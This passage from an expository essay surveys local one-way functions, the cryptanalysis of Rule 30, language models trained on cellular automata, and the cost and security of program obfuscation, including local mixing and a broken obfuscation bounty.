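*Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (Tan and Vasudevan, 2025) shows how to turn any test that distinguishes m output bits from random bits with advantage ε into an algorithm that recovers the n-bit input from about m(n/ε)² output bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if inversion is infeasible at the longer output length, the shorter output must be pseudorandom. Earlier theorems of this kind required a predicate with an input bit whose flip always flips the result, but this one works for any predicate.

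The theorem does not support the five-input predicate, however. A generator has more than n outputs, so the theorem applies only if inversion is hard with more than n³ outputs, but inversion is already easy with about n^1.5. By Applebaum's bound, the predicate would need at least eleven inputs before the theorem could help.

The latest attacks concern the wiring. Applebaum and Raykov (2016) had built further cryptographic tools on the assumption that non-trivial local functions are hard to invert whenever their wiring expands. In *Expander-Based Cryptography Meets Natural Proofs*, Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell (2022) suggested that some expanding wirings may be insecure, especially those that a very small circuit can generate. They proved that such wirings exist for a class of predicates, but only when the number of outputs grows faster than any polynomial in n.

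Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch*, removed that restriction. Their predicate combines the XOR of half its inputs with the majority vote of the other half, a popular choice that researchers had put forward as a challenge. They construct wirings with polynomially many outputs and a constant number of inputs per output, in which every moderately large set of outputs involves nearly as many different inputs as possible. An efficient test can still distinguish the outputs from random bits, so expansion is not enough for pseudorandomness, even with a good predicate. The attack relies on the algebraic structure of these wirings. Hair and Sahai don't claim that it affects random wiring, and they base an encryption scheme on the assumption that random wiring is secure.

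### Local functions from standard assumptions

Local one-way functions can also be built without relying on Goldreich's conjecture. In *Cryptography in NC0*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2006) convert an ordinary one-way function into one whose output bits each depend on at most four input bits. The conversion works for any one-way function that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, including candidates whose security rests on factoring, discrete logarithms or lattice problems.

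The method replaces f(x) with a *randomised encoding*, a function g(x, r) that takes extra random bits r. The output of g must determine f(x) and reveal nothing else about x. The XOR of four bits gives a simple example. Computed directly, x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ depends on all four. The encoding uses three random bits and outputs

x₁ ⊕ r₁,  r₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ r₂,  r₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ r₃,  r₃ ⊕ x₄.

Each of the four outputs depends on at most three bits. Their XOR is the original answer, because every random bit occurs twice and cancels. Apart from that, the outputs are completely random. Applebaum and colleagues extend this idea from XOR to much more complicated functions.

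The encoding g is as hard to invert as f. Suppose someone could invert g, and we want to invert f on an output y. By definition, we can generate a random encoding of y from y alone, and we give it to the inverter. The inverter returns a pair (x, r), and since the encoding determines the value of f, we know that f(x) = y.

Four inputs per output is close to the minimum for a function that is hard to invert. Applebaum and colleagues also construct a function with three, which is hard to invert if decoding random linear codes is hard. Two is impossible, because the resulting equations are always easy to solve.

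This theorem makes it very likely that local one-way functions exist, but it doesn't replace Goldreich's proposal. Applying the same conversion to a pseudorandom generator produces a local generator that stretches its seed only slightly. According to Applebaum's survey, all known candidates for local generators with large stretch are essentially random local functions.

### How long the description is

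Goldreich's function looks like a tiny program, and the predicate is indeed tiny. A table of its values has 2⁵ = 32 entries of one bit each. But the program also needs the wiring. To name one of n inputs takes log₂ n bits, so the wiring takes

m · d · log₂ n bits.

For 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the wiring takes 4,000 × 5 × 10, or about 200,000 bits. These sizes are only for illustration, since they are too small to be safe against the attack of Yang and colleagues. The order of the three XOR inputs and of the two AND inputs doesn't matter, so a more careful encoding needs only about 185,000 bits. Nearly all random wirings have a Kolmogorov complexity close to that number, for the same reason that nearly all random strings have one close to their length. The wiring is thousands of times longer than the predicate but still small by the standards of neural networks, since 200,000 bits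 is as much as 12,500 weights of 16 bits each.

An explicit expander graph, one that a short formula generates, would make the wiring much shorter to describe. Goldreich tried several and found them awkward at practical sizes. One simple construction needs 1,225 inputs to reach about the same expansion as random wiring with 256, although it uses only seven inputs per output instead of ten. These graphs have as many outputs as inputs. When there are many more outputs than inputs, constructing suitable graphs explicitly is listed as an open problem in Applebaum's survey. A rule that shortens the description could also make the function weak, because the attacks by Oliveira and colleagues and by Hair and Sahai both exploit structure in the wiring.

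The other way to shorten the wiring's description is to generate the wiring from a short seed with a pseudorandom generator G. The designer could, for example, pick a secret 128-bit seed, expand it into 200,000 bits of wiring, publish the wiring and destroy the seed. As with the seeded obfuscator, an attack that worked on this wiring but not on random wiring would distinguish G's output from random bits, so the function must be about as hard to invert as one with random wiring. The function's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of G and a few lines of code, even though the published program contains a table of 200,000 bits.

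However, a program that is short as written must contain the seed, and G's guarantee holds only against people who don't know the seed. The argument then no longer works, because an attack might need the seed as well as the wiring, and someone testing a string for randomness has no seed to give the attack.

Hair and Sahai's encryption scheme illustrates the risk. To make a key, they hide one of their weak wirings inside a much larger random one, and they conjecture that the result is hard to tell from a purely random wiring. But anyone who knows where the weak part is can recognise the outputs it produces. If a generator built its wirings this way, the seed would reveal a weakness that the table alone would not show. Nobody has a particular reason to suspect that an ordinary generator does this, so a public seed is a reasonable heuristic, but its security is an additional assumption.

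The functions that Applebaum and colleagues construct don't have this problem. One fixed program writes out the circuit for any input length n, so a complete description needs little more than that program and n. Some of the original functions also need a public random parameter. So if the standard assumptions hold, a local one-way function can have a very short description, without relying on a heuristic about the wiring.

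### From inverting to verifying

So far the attacker has wanted to find an input. Someone who inspects a program more often wants to know whether it can ever do a certain thing. Local functions make this second task hard as well. Fix an output string y and consider a program that accepts x if f(x) = y. With 4,000 output bits it consists of 4,000 checks, such as

reject unless x₁₇ ⊕ x₄₀₂ ⊕ x₆₃₀ ⊕ (x₅ AND x₉₁₁) = 1.

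Every line is easy to read. The question is whether any input passes all the checks.

A method that always answered such questions correctly could invert f. Suppose y is the output for some unknown input. We first ask whether the program accepts any input that begins with 0. If it does, we fix the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. We then do the same for each remaining bit. After 1,000 answers we have an input that the program accepts, so we have inverted f. Each question is about a program of the same simple kind, with some of its input bits fixed. So if f is one-way, no efficient method can answer all of these questions correctly.

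This leaves open whether the original program, with nothing fixed, is hard to judge. It is hard if f is a pseudorandom generator, by the earlier argument about programs that check whether G(x) equals y. Knowing the wiring doesn't help the reader, because the wiring of such a generator is already public.

If y came from coin tosses, the program almost certainly answers no on every input, so a single line could replace its 4,000 checks. The checks are therefore a hard-to-understand implementation of a trivial function, although no obfuscator produced them. As with the obfuscated programs of the previous section, a learner that minimised description length would prefer the much shorter version. A person who has only the checks can't efficiently discover that this version exists.

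An input that the program accepts is a short proof that the program accepts something, since anyone can check it by running the program, but there may be no comparably short proof that the program rejects everything. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits (2025)* conjectures that, with a suitable predicate and wiring, there is usually no such proof. Any reliable and efficiently checkable kind of certificate would then cover at most a tiny fraction of the strings that f never outputs. The five-input predicate is a candidate. If the conjecture is right, someone who tried all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs and found that the program rejects every one would usually have no short proof to show anyone else.

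## Rule 30 and other cellular automata

Goldreich's function applies a small rule once, and its security depends on how the designer wires the inputs to the outputs. A cellular automaton has the plainest possible wiring, in which each cell depends only on its neighbours, but it applies the rule again and again. The simplest kind is the *elementary* cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change at the same moment. A cell's new value depends on its own old value and on the old values of its left and right neighbours. Three bits have eight possible settings, so eight bits specify a rule completely, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is those eight bits read as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

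| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The same table as a formula is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

If the starting row contains a single 1 (usually drawn as a black cell) and zeros everywhere else, the first rows are:

| Step | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
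|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step. Its left side develops regular stripes, but the column under the original black cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks like a series of coin tosses.

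### The centre column as a random source

Wolfram (1986), in *Cryptography with Cellular Automata*, proposed using Rule 30 to encrypt messages. The automaton runs on a ring of N cells, and the secret key is their starting values. The successive values of one chosen cell form a stream of bits, which the sender XORs with the message. A receiver who has the key can regenerate the stream and XOR it with the encrypted message to recover the original.

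Wolfram's evidence for the proposal was experimental, and he offered no proof of security. The centre column that grows from a single black cell passed a standard set of statistical tests at lengths up to 2¹⁹ (about half a million) bits. A ring of N cells has only 2^N possible rows, so it must eventually repeat, but the longest cycle grew roughly as 2^(0.61N). With 53 cells it was 40,114,679,273 steps long. Wolfram wrote that the cipher relied on the difficulty of finding the starting row from the stream, and that no known systematic method did this in less than exponential time.

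Later simulations also support the impression of randomness. In *Statistical equilibrium in deterministic cellular automata*, Taati (2015) started a ring of 50,000 cells with only about 5% ones. As Rule 30 ran, the frequencies of short patterns came to look like those of fair coin tosses. Taati also mentions that Mathematica uses Rule 30 as one of its random number generators.

Passing statistical tests is much weaker than pseudorandomness, which requires that *no* efficient test can distinguish the output from random, including tests designed with the rule in mind. For example, one automaton replaces each cell with the XOR of itself and its right neighbour. If the starting row comes from fair coin tosses, any block of n neighbouring cells almost surely takes each of its 2ⁿ possible patterns equally often in the long run, so a test that counts patterns will find nothing wrong. But every later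 cell is an XOR of starting cells, and an attacker who sees enough of them can find the starting row by Gaussian elimination.

Rule 30 resists that particular attack because of the OR. Since

centre OR right = centre ⊕ right ⊕ (centre AND right),

the rule combines XORs with a single AND, as the five-input predicate of the previous section does. It still has a statistical weakness. The OR gives 1 for three of the four settings of its inputs, so the new cell is the opposite of its left neighbour three quarters of the time. Every non-linear elementary rule has some flaw of this kind. According to Martin (2008), in *Analyse des suites aléatoires engendrées par des automates cellulaires*, none of them is correlation-immune, which would require the new cell to be statistically independent of each single input. Martin concludes that this limits their cryptographic use.

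### Working backwards from two columns

A more serious weakness comes from the way the left neighbour enters the formula. Flipping it always flips the result, a property that mathematicians call *left-permutive*. We can therefore solve for it:

left = new cell XOR (centre OR right).

This makes a single step of Rule 30 easy to undo. Given a row, we choose values for the two rightmost cells of the previous row, and the formula fixes the others one by one, from right to left. The two cells can take four combinations of values, so a row has at most four predecessors. Any difficulty in recovering the starting row must come from running many steps and showing the attacker only one column.

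The formula also lets us compute a column from the two columns to its right. Suppose we know only columns 0 and 1 of the table above, which read 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The value in column −1 must be 1 XOR (1 OR 0) = 0 at step 0 and 0 XOR (1 OR 1) = 1 at step 1. Continuing down gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which matches the table. Columns −1 and 0 then give column −2 as 0, 0, 1. Each new column is one entry shorter than the last, so the known cells form a triangle that extends to the left. On a ring of N cells, N − 1 entries of one column and N − 2 of the column to its right are enough to recover the whole starting row.

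Wolfram described this reconstruction in his original proposal and credited it to Carl and Richard Feynman. But the cipher reveals only one column, and he expected finding the other to take more than polynomial time. *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata* (Meier and Staffelbach, 1991) showed that finding the second column is much easier than it looks at practical sizes, because few second columns are compatible with a given first one.

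The reason is again the OR. While the observed column stays at 0, a right neighbour that becomes 1 must stay at 1, because its next value is 0 XOR (1 OR anything), which is 1. A run of n zeros therefore leaves only about n possibilities for the neighbouring column, instead of the 2ⁿ one might expect. Other observed columns also limit the possibilities, though less severely. For rings of 17 cells, Meier and Staffelbach found an average of about 42 compatible neighbouring columns, compared with 131,072 possible starting rows.

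Their attack assumes that the attacker knows part of the message and therefore part of the stream:

1. Guess random values for the starting cells to the right of the observed one.
2. Use these and the observed column to compute the column to its right.
3. Reconstruct everything to the left, which gives a candidate for the starting row.
4. Run the automaton from that row and compare the result with the observed stream. If they differ, start again.

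The guess in the first step is almost always wrong, but many wrong guesses still produce the correct neighbouring column, which is all the third step requires. Meier and Staffelbach give an example with five cells. The starting row is 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the first cell's values over time are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the attacker guesses 1 for the second cell, the neighbouring column comes out correctly as 1, 1, 1, 0 whatever the other three guesses are, so the attack succeeds on the first attempt with probability 1/2.

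The effort grows slowly with the size of the ring. Meier and Staffelbach attacked 100 random keys at each size and averaged the number of attempts over the easier half:

| Cells in the ring (key length in bits) | Average attempts, easier half of the keys |
|---|---|
| 50 | 24 |
| 100 | 334 |
| 130 | 1,626 |
| 200 | 23,368 |

Wolfram had suggested 127 cells for practical use. With 300 cells, the easiest 27% of keys took about 272,000 attempts on average, which was still feasible on a personal computer in 1991. Meier and Staffelbach estimated by extrapolation that 2⁵⁰ attempts would be enough for somewhere between 750 and 900 cells, and concluded that a secure key would need about 1,000 bits.

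Rule 30 could still be a one-way function despite the attack. The attack's running time may grow faster than any polynomial in N, so a large enough ring could be safe. But nobody has given a positive reason to believe that it is. Spencer, in *Pseudorandom Bit Generators from Enhanced Cellular Automata*, writes that elementary automata produce statistically sound generators but that nobody has shown they have the hardness cryptography requires.

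### What remains unproved about the centre column

The cipher starts from a secret random row, but the original centre column grows from a single black cell. The column involves no secret, so the definition of a pseudorandom generator does not apply to it. Anyone can recognise it by running the rule. Its first n bits also have very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program and the number n are enough to produce them. For a billion bits, n takes only a few dozen bits to write down.

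Even so, very basic questions about the column remain open. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, or does it eventually repeat itself forever?
2. Do 0 and 1 each make up half of it in the long run?
3. Does computing its nth cell take at least about n steps of work, or is there a shortcut?

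According to *Rule 30*, the website of an independent project called Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, all three problems were still open in October 2026. The column does not become periodic within the first billion steps. Tech in Japan's *$ 30,000 for solving the problems of Rule 30 for cellular automata* reproduces Wolfram's count of 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros among the column's first billion cells. The difference of about 50,000 is unremarkable, since the difference between heads and tails in a billion fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 32,000.

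Much less has been proved. Erica Jen showed that at most one column of a pattern with finitely many starting ones can be eventually periodic, which leaves open whether the centre column is the exception. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column of such a pattern eventually becomes constant. The proof again uses the leftward reconstruction. If a column were 0 forever, the row would need ones at every second cell arbitrarily far to the left, but a finite pattern has only zeros that far out. Condrey also shows that if all the starting ones lie within w cells of the centre, the centre cell can keep its initial value for at most the first w + 2 rows. The next case, a column that eventually alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, is still open.

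The third question has seen even less progress. One kind of shortcut would be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n one at a time and then outputs the nth cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells to show that any such machine reading the lowest digit first would need at least 8,191 states. This does not rule out larger machines or other kinds of shortcut.

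We would learn little about cryptography from answers to the first two questions. The Thue–Morse sequence, whose nth term is 1 when n has an odd number of ones in binary, never becomes periodic and contains equal shares of 0 and 1, yet a finite automaton with two states can compute it. A positive answer to the third question would rule out shortcuts for someone who knows the starting row, but a cipher's attacker does not know it.

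### One-way functions in a single step

Cellular automata can have a much firmer cryptographic basis if their designer can choose more than an eight-entry table. In *Cryptography by Cellular Automata or How Fast Can Complexity Emerge in Nature?*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2010) concluded that one step can be enough to make an automaton's starting configuration hard to recover.

Their automaton is a two-dimensional grid in which each cell's new value depends on a few nearby cells, and the rule may differ from cell to cell. The attacker knows all the rules. The result assumes that decoding random linear codes is infeasible. In that problem, someone multiplies a secret string of bits by a public random matrix of bits, flips a small random fraction of the results, and asks for the secret. Gaussian elimination would find the secret if no bits were flipped, but no efficient method is known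 for the problem with flipped bits, despite long study.

If the assumption holds, there is a two-dimensional automaton whose single step is a one-way function, hard to invert for almost all starting configurations. There is also one whose single step gives a pseudorandom generator. The generator outputs all the cells after the step and some of the cells from before the step, so its output is longer than the random starting configuration. Both constructions use randomised encodings, as in the same researchers' earlier work on local functions, but here each output must also depend only on nearby cells on the grid.

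The second dimension is essential because on a line, an efficient method can always find a starting row that leads to a given result in one step, whatever the local rules are. On a grid, the same problem is NP-hard in the worst case. That does not by itself make typical cases hard, so Applebaum and colleagues needed the assumption about codes.

The geometry of a grid helps an attacker. A square grid of n cells can be cut in half along a line of about √n cells, so an attacker can try all values near the cut and solve the two halves separately. Repeating this gives an attack that takes 2^(O(√n)) steps, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ but still infeasible for large grids. The security of the constructions matches this limit. The geometry also rules out some uses, such as a pseudorandom generator that runs for a constant number of steps and whose output is longer than its seed by a constant factor.

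A grid is therefore a poor expander, so the result is surprising given the role of expansion in Goldreich's proposal. Goldreich commented that the work of Applebaum and colleagues weakens the connection between expansion and hardness, or at least suggests that much less expansion is enough for hardness than people had suspected.

These automata, like the same researchers' earlier local functions, have short descriptions, because one short program can write out the rules for a grid of any size. That program is longer than the eight bits that specify Rule 30, but breaking one of these automata would require a breakthrough on a well-studied problem, and nothing comparable is known about Rule 30.

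### Language models trained on Rules 15, 30 and 54

Whether a rule is hard to invert is a separate question from whether a neural network can learn to predict it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested prediction by training language models on three elementary automata. Each automaton ran for 48 steps on a grid of 64 cells, and the training data totalled 100 million tokens, the small units in which language models process data.

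The purpose was to separate the structure that a learner with limited computing time absorbs into its weights from the part of the data that it can't predict and has to treat as random. Finzi and colleagues call the structure epiplexity. A rough measure of it is the area between the curve of the model's prediction error during training and the curve's final level. The area is small if the model never improves, or improves quickly and then stops, and large if it improves gradually over a long time.

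The three rules produced these three outcomes:

| Rule | New cell | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | The models learned it quickly, and there was little structure to absorb |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | The data stayed unpredictable, and the models learned almost nothing |
| 54 | centre XOR (left OR right) | The models learned it slowly and absorbed much structure |

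Rule 15 is easy because each step only moves every value one place to the right and flips it. After 48 steps on a ring, the flips cancel, so each cell has the value that started 48 places to its left.

The formulas for Rules 30 and 54 are identical except that the left and centre cells are swapped, so they have the same length and use the same operations. Each rule number also takes eight bits. Any measure of simplicity based only on the size of the rule gives them the same score, yet the models learned a great deal from one and almost nothing from the other. The size of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how well a learner will handle its long-run behaviour.

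These models' failure on Rule 30 after this much training doesn't show that the task is infeasible. A program of a few lines can compute the last row exactly from the starting row with 64 × 48 = 3,072 applications of the rule. A network with enough layers could do the same, but training did not find one.

Rule 30 is a warning for the argument from simplicity, because its short description does not make its behaviour easy to understand. The whole rule fits in a table of eight bits, and after four decades nobody can prove that its centre column does not end up alternating between 0 and 1. But Rule 30 is not an example of obfuscation, because nobody knows of a plainer version of it. If recovering the starting row of a large ring really is infeasible, the difficulty lies in the map from starting row to output stream itself.

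## The size of the program as written

Nobody knows a plainer version of Rule 30, but an obfuscated program always has a plainer version, and the program's short description contains it. In the earlier example with assumed sizes, a recipe of about 1.1 megabytes reproduces a terabyte of obfuscated code, and one megabyte of that recipe is the plain version, P. Anyone who had the recipe could read P and ignore the rest.

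The obfuscated program can therefore be compressed, but as written it still takes up a terabyte. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this difference, but storage depends on the bits a system actually holds. A system with room for ten megabytes of code couldn't hold the obfuscated program, though it could hold the recipe and rebuild the program before each run. Anyone could then read P in the system's memory. (A compressed copy of P would look like noise, but the system would need the decompressor in order to run, and a reader could use it too.) The obfuscator would also be unnecessary, since deleting it and the seed would save about 100 kilobytes without changing the system's behavior.

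A program's size as written can therefore penalise obfuscation even where K barely does. In the example, obfuscation raises K by at most a tenth but multiplies the size by a million. Whether training favours small size is a separate question. The obfuscation premise also depends on how large obfuscated programs have to be, and real overheads range from a factor of billions to almost nothing.

### The two password checks compared

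A plain check for a 256-bit password containing both 0s and 1s needs only 256 gates. It ANDs the inputs that should be 1, ORs the inputs that should be 0, negates the OR, and ANDs the two results. For the password 1011, the check is x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄ AND NOT x₂, which takes four gates. The hash check computes H and then compares the result with h. The comparison takes about another 256 gates. Suppose H takes 300,000 gates, which is the right order of magnitude for a standard hash function such as SHA-256.

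On its own, the hash check is more than a thousand times as large as the plain check, so a preference for small circuits would clearly favor the plain check. But the extra 300,000 gates are only 0.003% of a network equivalent to ten billion gates. A program with a thousand passwords also needs only one copy of H, because it can compute H(x) once and compare the result with a thousand stored values.

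If we count bits of program text instead of gates, hashing can even make a program shorter. Let the password be a million random bits. The plain check has to contain all of them, while the hash check contains a 256-bit h and the code for H, which might take 20,000 bits. Strictly speaking, the two programs no longer compute the same function, because such an H maps many inputs to the same output and the hash check accepts some wrong passwords. But if H is a good cryptographic hash function, nobody can find one of these, so no feasible set of tests or training examples would reveal the difference. A learner that minimised the length of the text would prefer the obfuscated check. (A circuit gains nothing this way, because H has to process all million input bits.)

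### What general-purpose obfuscation costs

Hashing works for password checks and a few similar programs. Obfuscating arbitrary programs adds far more overhead, which Canetti, Chamon and colleagues attribute to the roundabout structure of recent iO constructions in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*. In these constructions, the obfuscated program is a compressed store of "garbled" programs, each of which works on only one input. To run it on an input x, the user unpacks the garbled program for x and runs that. Canetti and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive and regard general-purpose obfuscation as a purely theoretical tool so far.

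The few implementations support this. One is by Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a "4-bit circuit" can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If that means four input bits and one output bit, a table of all the circuit's answers has 16 entries, so the file is 25 billion times as long as the table. The table would be a perfect indistinguishability obfuscation, since equivalent circuits have the same table, but its length doubles with every additional input bit, reaching about 18 quintillion entries at 64 bits. The roadmap in *Machina iO*, by PSE, the foundation programme that runs the team, still lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more as a goal for 2026.

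In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) present a newer scheme that starts from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one function of an encrypted message and nothing else about it. Earlier schemes converted functional encryption into iO by running the encryption algorithm again for every input bit. Suegami and colleagues use matrix products instead, and estimate that this makes the conversion at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster in the setting they compare, so that it takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated time for running the obfuscated program.

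By that last figure, the rest is still very slow. Even if the conversion took a single operation, the whole run would take more than 10³³ operations, which would keep a machine that performs 10¹⁸ a second busy for over 30 million years. The scheme's security is also unsettled, since it depends partly on an assumption that Suegami and colleagues introduced. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current iO candidates based on lattices, the kind that might withstand quantum computers, rely on new and non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken.

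Theorists have already found ways to make obfuscated programs much shorter than these implementations suggest. If such large overheads were unavoidable, size as written would be an excellent choice for M. Theorists measure the overhead by the *rate*, the length of the original program divided by the length of the obfuscated one. Jain, Jin and colleagues report in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* that existing constructions reach a rate of 1/2, so a large program only doubles in length. In the example above, the obfuscated program would be about two megabytes instead of a terabyte.

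For a large class of programs, Jain and colleagues produce an obfuscated program less than twice the size of the original. They split a program into a public part, which may be long, and a secret part, and obfuscate only the secret part. For instance, a program might contain a long public puzzle and one secret bit, and reveal the bit to anyone who enters a solution. Older schemes obfuscate both, so the obfuscated part grows with the puzzle. In the new scheme, it grows only with the secret part. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than iO, since it covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a particular formal system. Extending it to all equivalent pairs requires stronger assumptions.

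So a small obfuscated component in a large, otherwise readable program could add very little to the program's length, as the hash check does, but it may add many gates. The rate measures the length of the obfuscated text, and running that text requires a long evaluation procedure. A network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers can't loop, so it needs separate gates for every step of that procedure. Its size would depend on the obfuscated program's running time, which remains enormous.

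Nobody has proved that the number of gates must grow this much. For a circuit of ten billion gates, the lower bound by Lu and colleagues is about 300 million extra gates, or 3%, if we ignore constant factors. Obfuscators that add far fewer gates than current schemes may therefore be possible.

### Obfuscation by local mixing

Canetti and colleagues look for one in an old idea, which is to make many small random changes to a program, none of which affects what it computes. Programmers have long sold tools that work like this, and attackers have invariably undone the results. The new proposal applies the idea to *reversible circuits*. These have a fixed number n of wires, each carrying one bit, and every gate has the form

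a ← a ⊕ f(b, c),

where a, b and c are three different wires and f is any function of two bits. Applying the same gate twice restores a, so anyone can run such a circuit backwards. Standard methods turn an ordinary circuit into a reversible one with only a constant-factor increase in size.

A mixing step removes a few gates and inserts others that have the same combined effect. Consider these two gates:

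1. a ← a ⊕ (b AND c)
2. d ← d ⊕ (a AND e)

The second gate reads the wire that the first one changes, so we can't simply swap them. But we can replace them with six gates:

1. d ← d ⊕ (a AND e)
2. a ← a ⊕ (b AND c)
3. w ← w ⊕ (b AND c)
4. d ← d ⊕ (w AND e)
5. w ← w ⊕ (b AND c)
6. d ← d ⊕ (w AND e)

The first two gates are the original gates in reverse order, which leaves d without the contribution of (b AND c AND e). The other four add it back. The wire w can be any wire not already involved. Its initial value reaches d twice and cancels, and w ends up as it started. The replacement therefore uses a wire that the original gates did not, and later steps can select some of these six gates together with their new neighbours.

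Reordering gates that don't affect each other would hide nothing. Most pairs of gates in a random circuit can change places, but a reader can undo all such changes by sorting the gates into a standard order. The procedure therefore works on groups of gates that interact.

It has two stages, which Canetti and colleagues describe in the full version of their work. The *inflationary* stage starts from a random circuit with slightly more than n gates and replaces small groups of gates with larger ones, as in the example, until there are roughly n⁴ gates. The *kneading* stage then makes roughly n⁵ further replacements, each swapping a larger group for another of the same size. With 64 wires, n⁴ is about 17 million and n⁵ is about a billion.

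The second stage, kneading, is needed because the first, inflation, is easy to reverse. An attacker can repeatedly search for small groups of gates and replace them with even smaller ones. Canetti and colleagues analyse this with the *complexity gap* of a circuit, the number of its gates minus the number in the smallest circuit with the same function. Inflation creates a large gap, but the gap consists of many small pieces, each confined to a few neighbouring gates. Kneading is supposed to spread the gap out until no small group of gates looks larger than necessary, even though the whole circuit is far larger than it needs to be.

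The gap also indicates how many equivalent circuits an obfuscator can choose from. If a circuit has g gates more than it needs, at least b^(g/2) circuits of the same size compute the same function, where b is the number of different gates, about 8n³ for n wires. We can construct this many by appending g/2 arbitrary gates to the smallest circuit, each followed by a copy of itself, which cancels it. With 64 wires, b is about two million, so every two spare gates multiply the number of alternatives by at least that much. Circuits padded this way are easy to simplify, so the obfuscator has to find alternatives that are harder to simplify.

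### How secure local mixing is

Canetti and colleagues prove only part of the security claim. They assume an obfuscator for random circuits of limited length and use it to build an obfuscator for every circuit:

1. Obfuscate a random circuit twice, independently, and attach the second result in reverse order to the first. The combined circuit returns every input unchanged.
2. Generate such circuits until one begins with the gate that is to be hidden, and delete that gate. Since the gate undoes itself, what remains has the same effect as the gate.
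3. Do this for every gate of the original circuit, join the pieces in order, and obfuscate the stretch around each joint again.

The proof that this gives iO needs a new assumption, which is roughly that a long random circuit with a given overall function hides what its separate segments compute. This extends a conjecture by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that random reversible circuits compute functions that look random. Canetti and colleagues warn that the new assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false, because nobody knows how to generate the circuits it describes.

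They offer informal arguments and conjectures for the other part, the claim that local mixing obfuscates random circuits, and call their analysis "far from rigorous". They also identify one limit on any such procedure. If a reasonably short chain of small replacements connected every two equivalent circuits of the same size, that chain would be a short proof of their equivalence, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Local mixing therefore can't be expected to scramble a circuit completely. At best, it can make the remaining traces infeasible to find.

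The obfuscated circuit has n wires, like the original, and its size is proportional to the original number of gates. The abstract of the published version gives a factor proportional to the security setting, while the full version says only that the factor is polynomial. The full version's recipe turns each original gate into at least about n⁴ gates, so even this relatively efficient proposal would multiply the number of gates in a 64-wire circuit by millions.

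The method has had one public test. The Ethereum Foundation and two partners used their implementation of it to expand a random program of 1,024 operations on 64 bits to over 200,000 operations. In November 2024 they offered $10,000 to anyone who could find an equivalent program with at most 1,024 operations. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (Killari, 2025) describes how this was done with peephole optimisation, a technique that compilers use to simplify code.

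Killari first built a table of the shortest way to write every program with up to three operations on up to four variables. The attack took pieces of two to ten lines from the obfuscated program and replaced each with a shorter equivalent whenever the table contained one. This alone removed more than half of the operations. Randomly swapping lines that don't affect each other exposed further pieces. So did a test for whether a piece with five to eight variables could do without one of them. The program shrank to 1,023 operations and eventually to fewer than 800, well below the original. (An equivalence check on all 2⁶⁴ inputs is impractical, so the organisers compared the programs on random inputs.)

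The organisers acknowledged a bug in their obfuscator that had made the challenge easier, so the result doesn't refute the method. Their program was also tiny compared with the 17 million gates suggested in the full recipe for 64 wires. Still, the attack shows how a preference for small size might work against obfuscation. Killari stripped away what the obfuscator had added by repeatedly looking for something shorter, without trying to understand the program. If kneading works as intended, the same attack would get stuck, because no small change would make the program shorter. The obfuscated program would still be longer than the plain one, but a learner that preferred shorter programs and improved its own by small steps could not reach the plain version that way.

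In *Is Boolean Obfuscation Easy?*, Morris suggests a test that hides something closer to a secret worth hiding. The test would obfuscate a circuit that recognises one 128-bit string, alternating between random replacements and the best available simplification, and measure how long an attacker needs to find the string. The simplification steps would remove the redundancy that known tools can remove, leaving only redundancy that is harder to eliminate. Morris reports no results.

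### When the smallest circuit is the obfuscated one

So far the obfuscated program has usually been larger than the plain one, but a simple construction shows that it need not be. Barak and colleagues' inefficient obfuscator, mentioned earlier, searches through circuits of the same size as the original circuit C. Suppose it instead searches through all circuits in order of size, and alphabetically within each size, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. The output still depends only on that function, so equivalent circuits give identical outputs and the search remains a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator.

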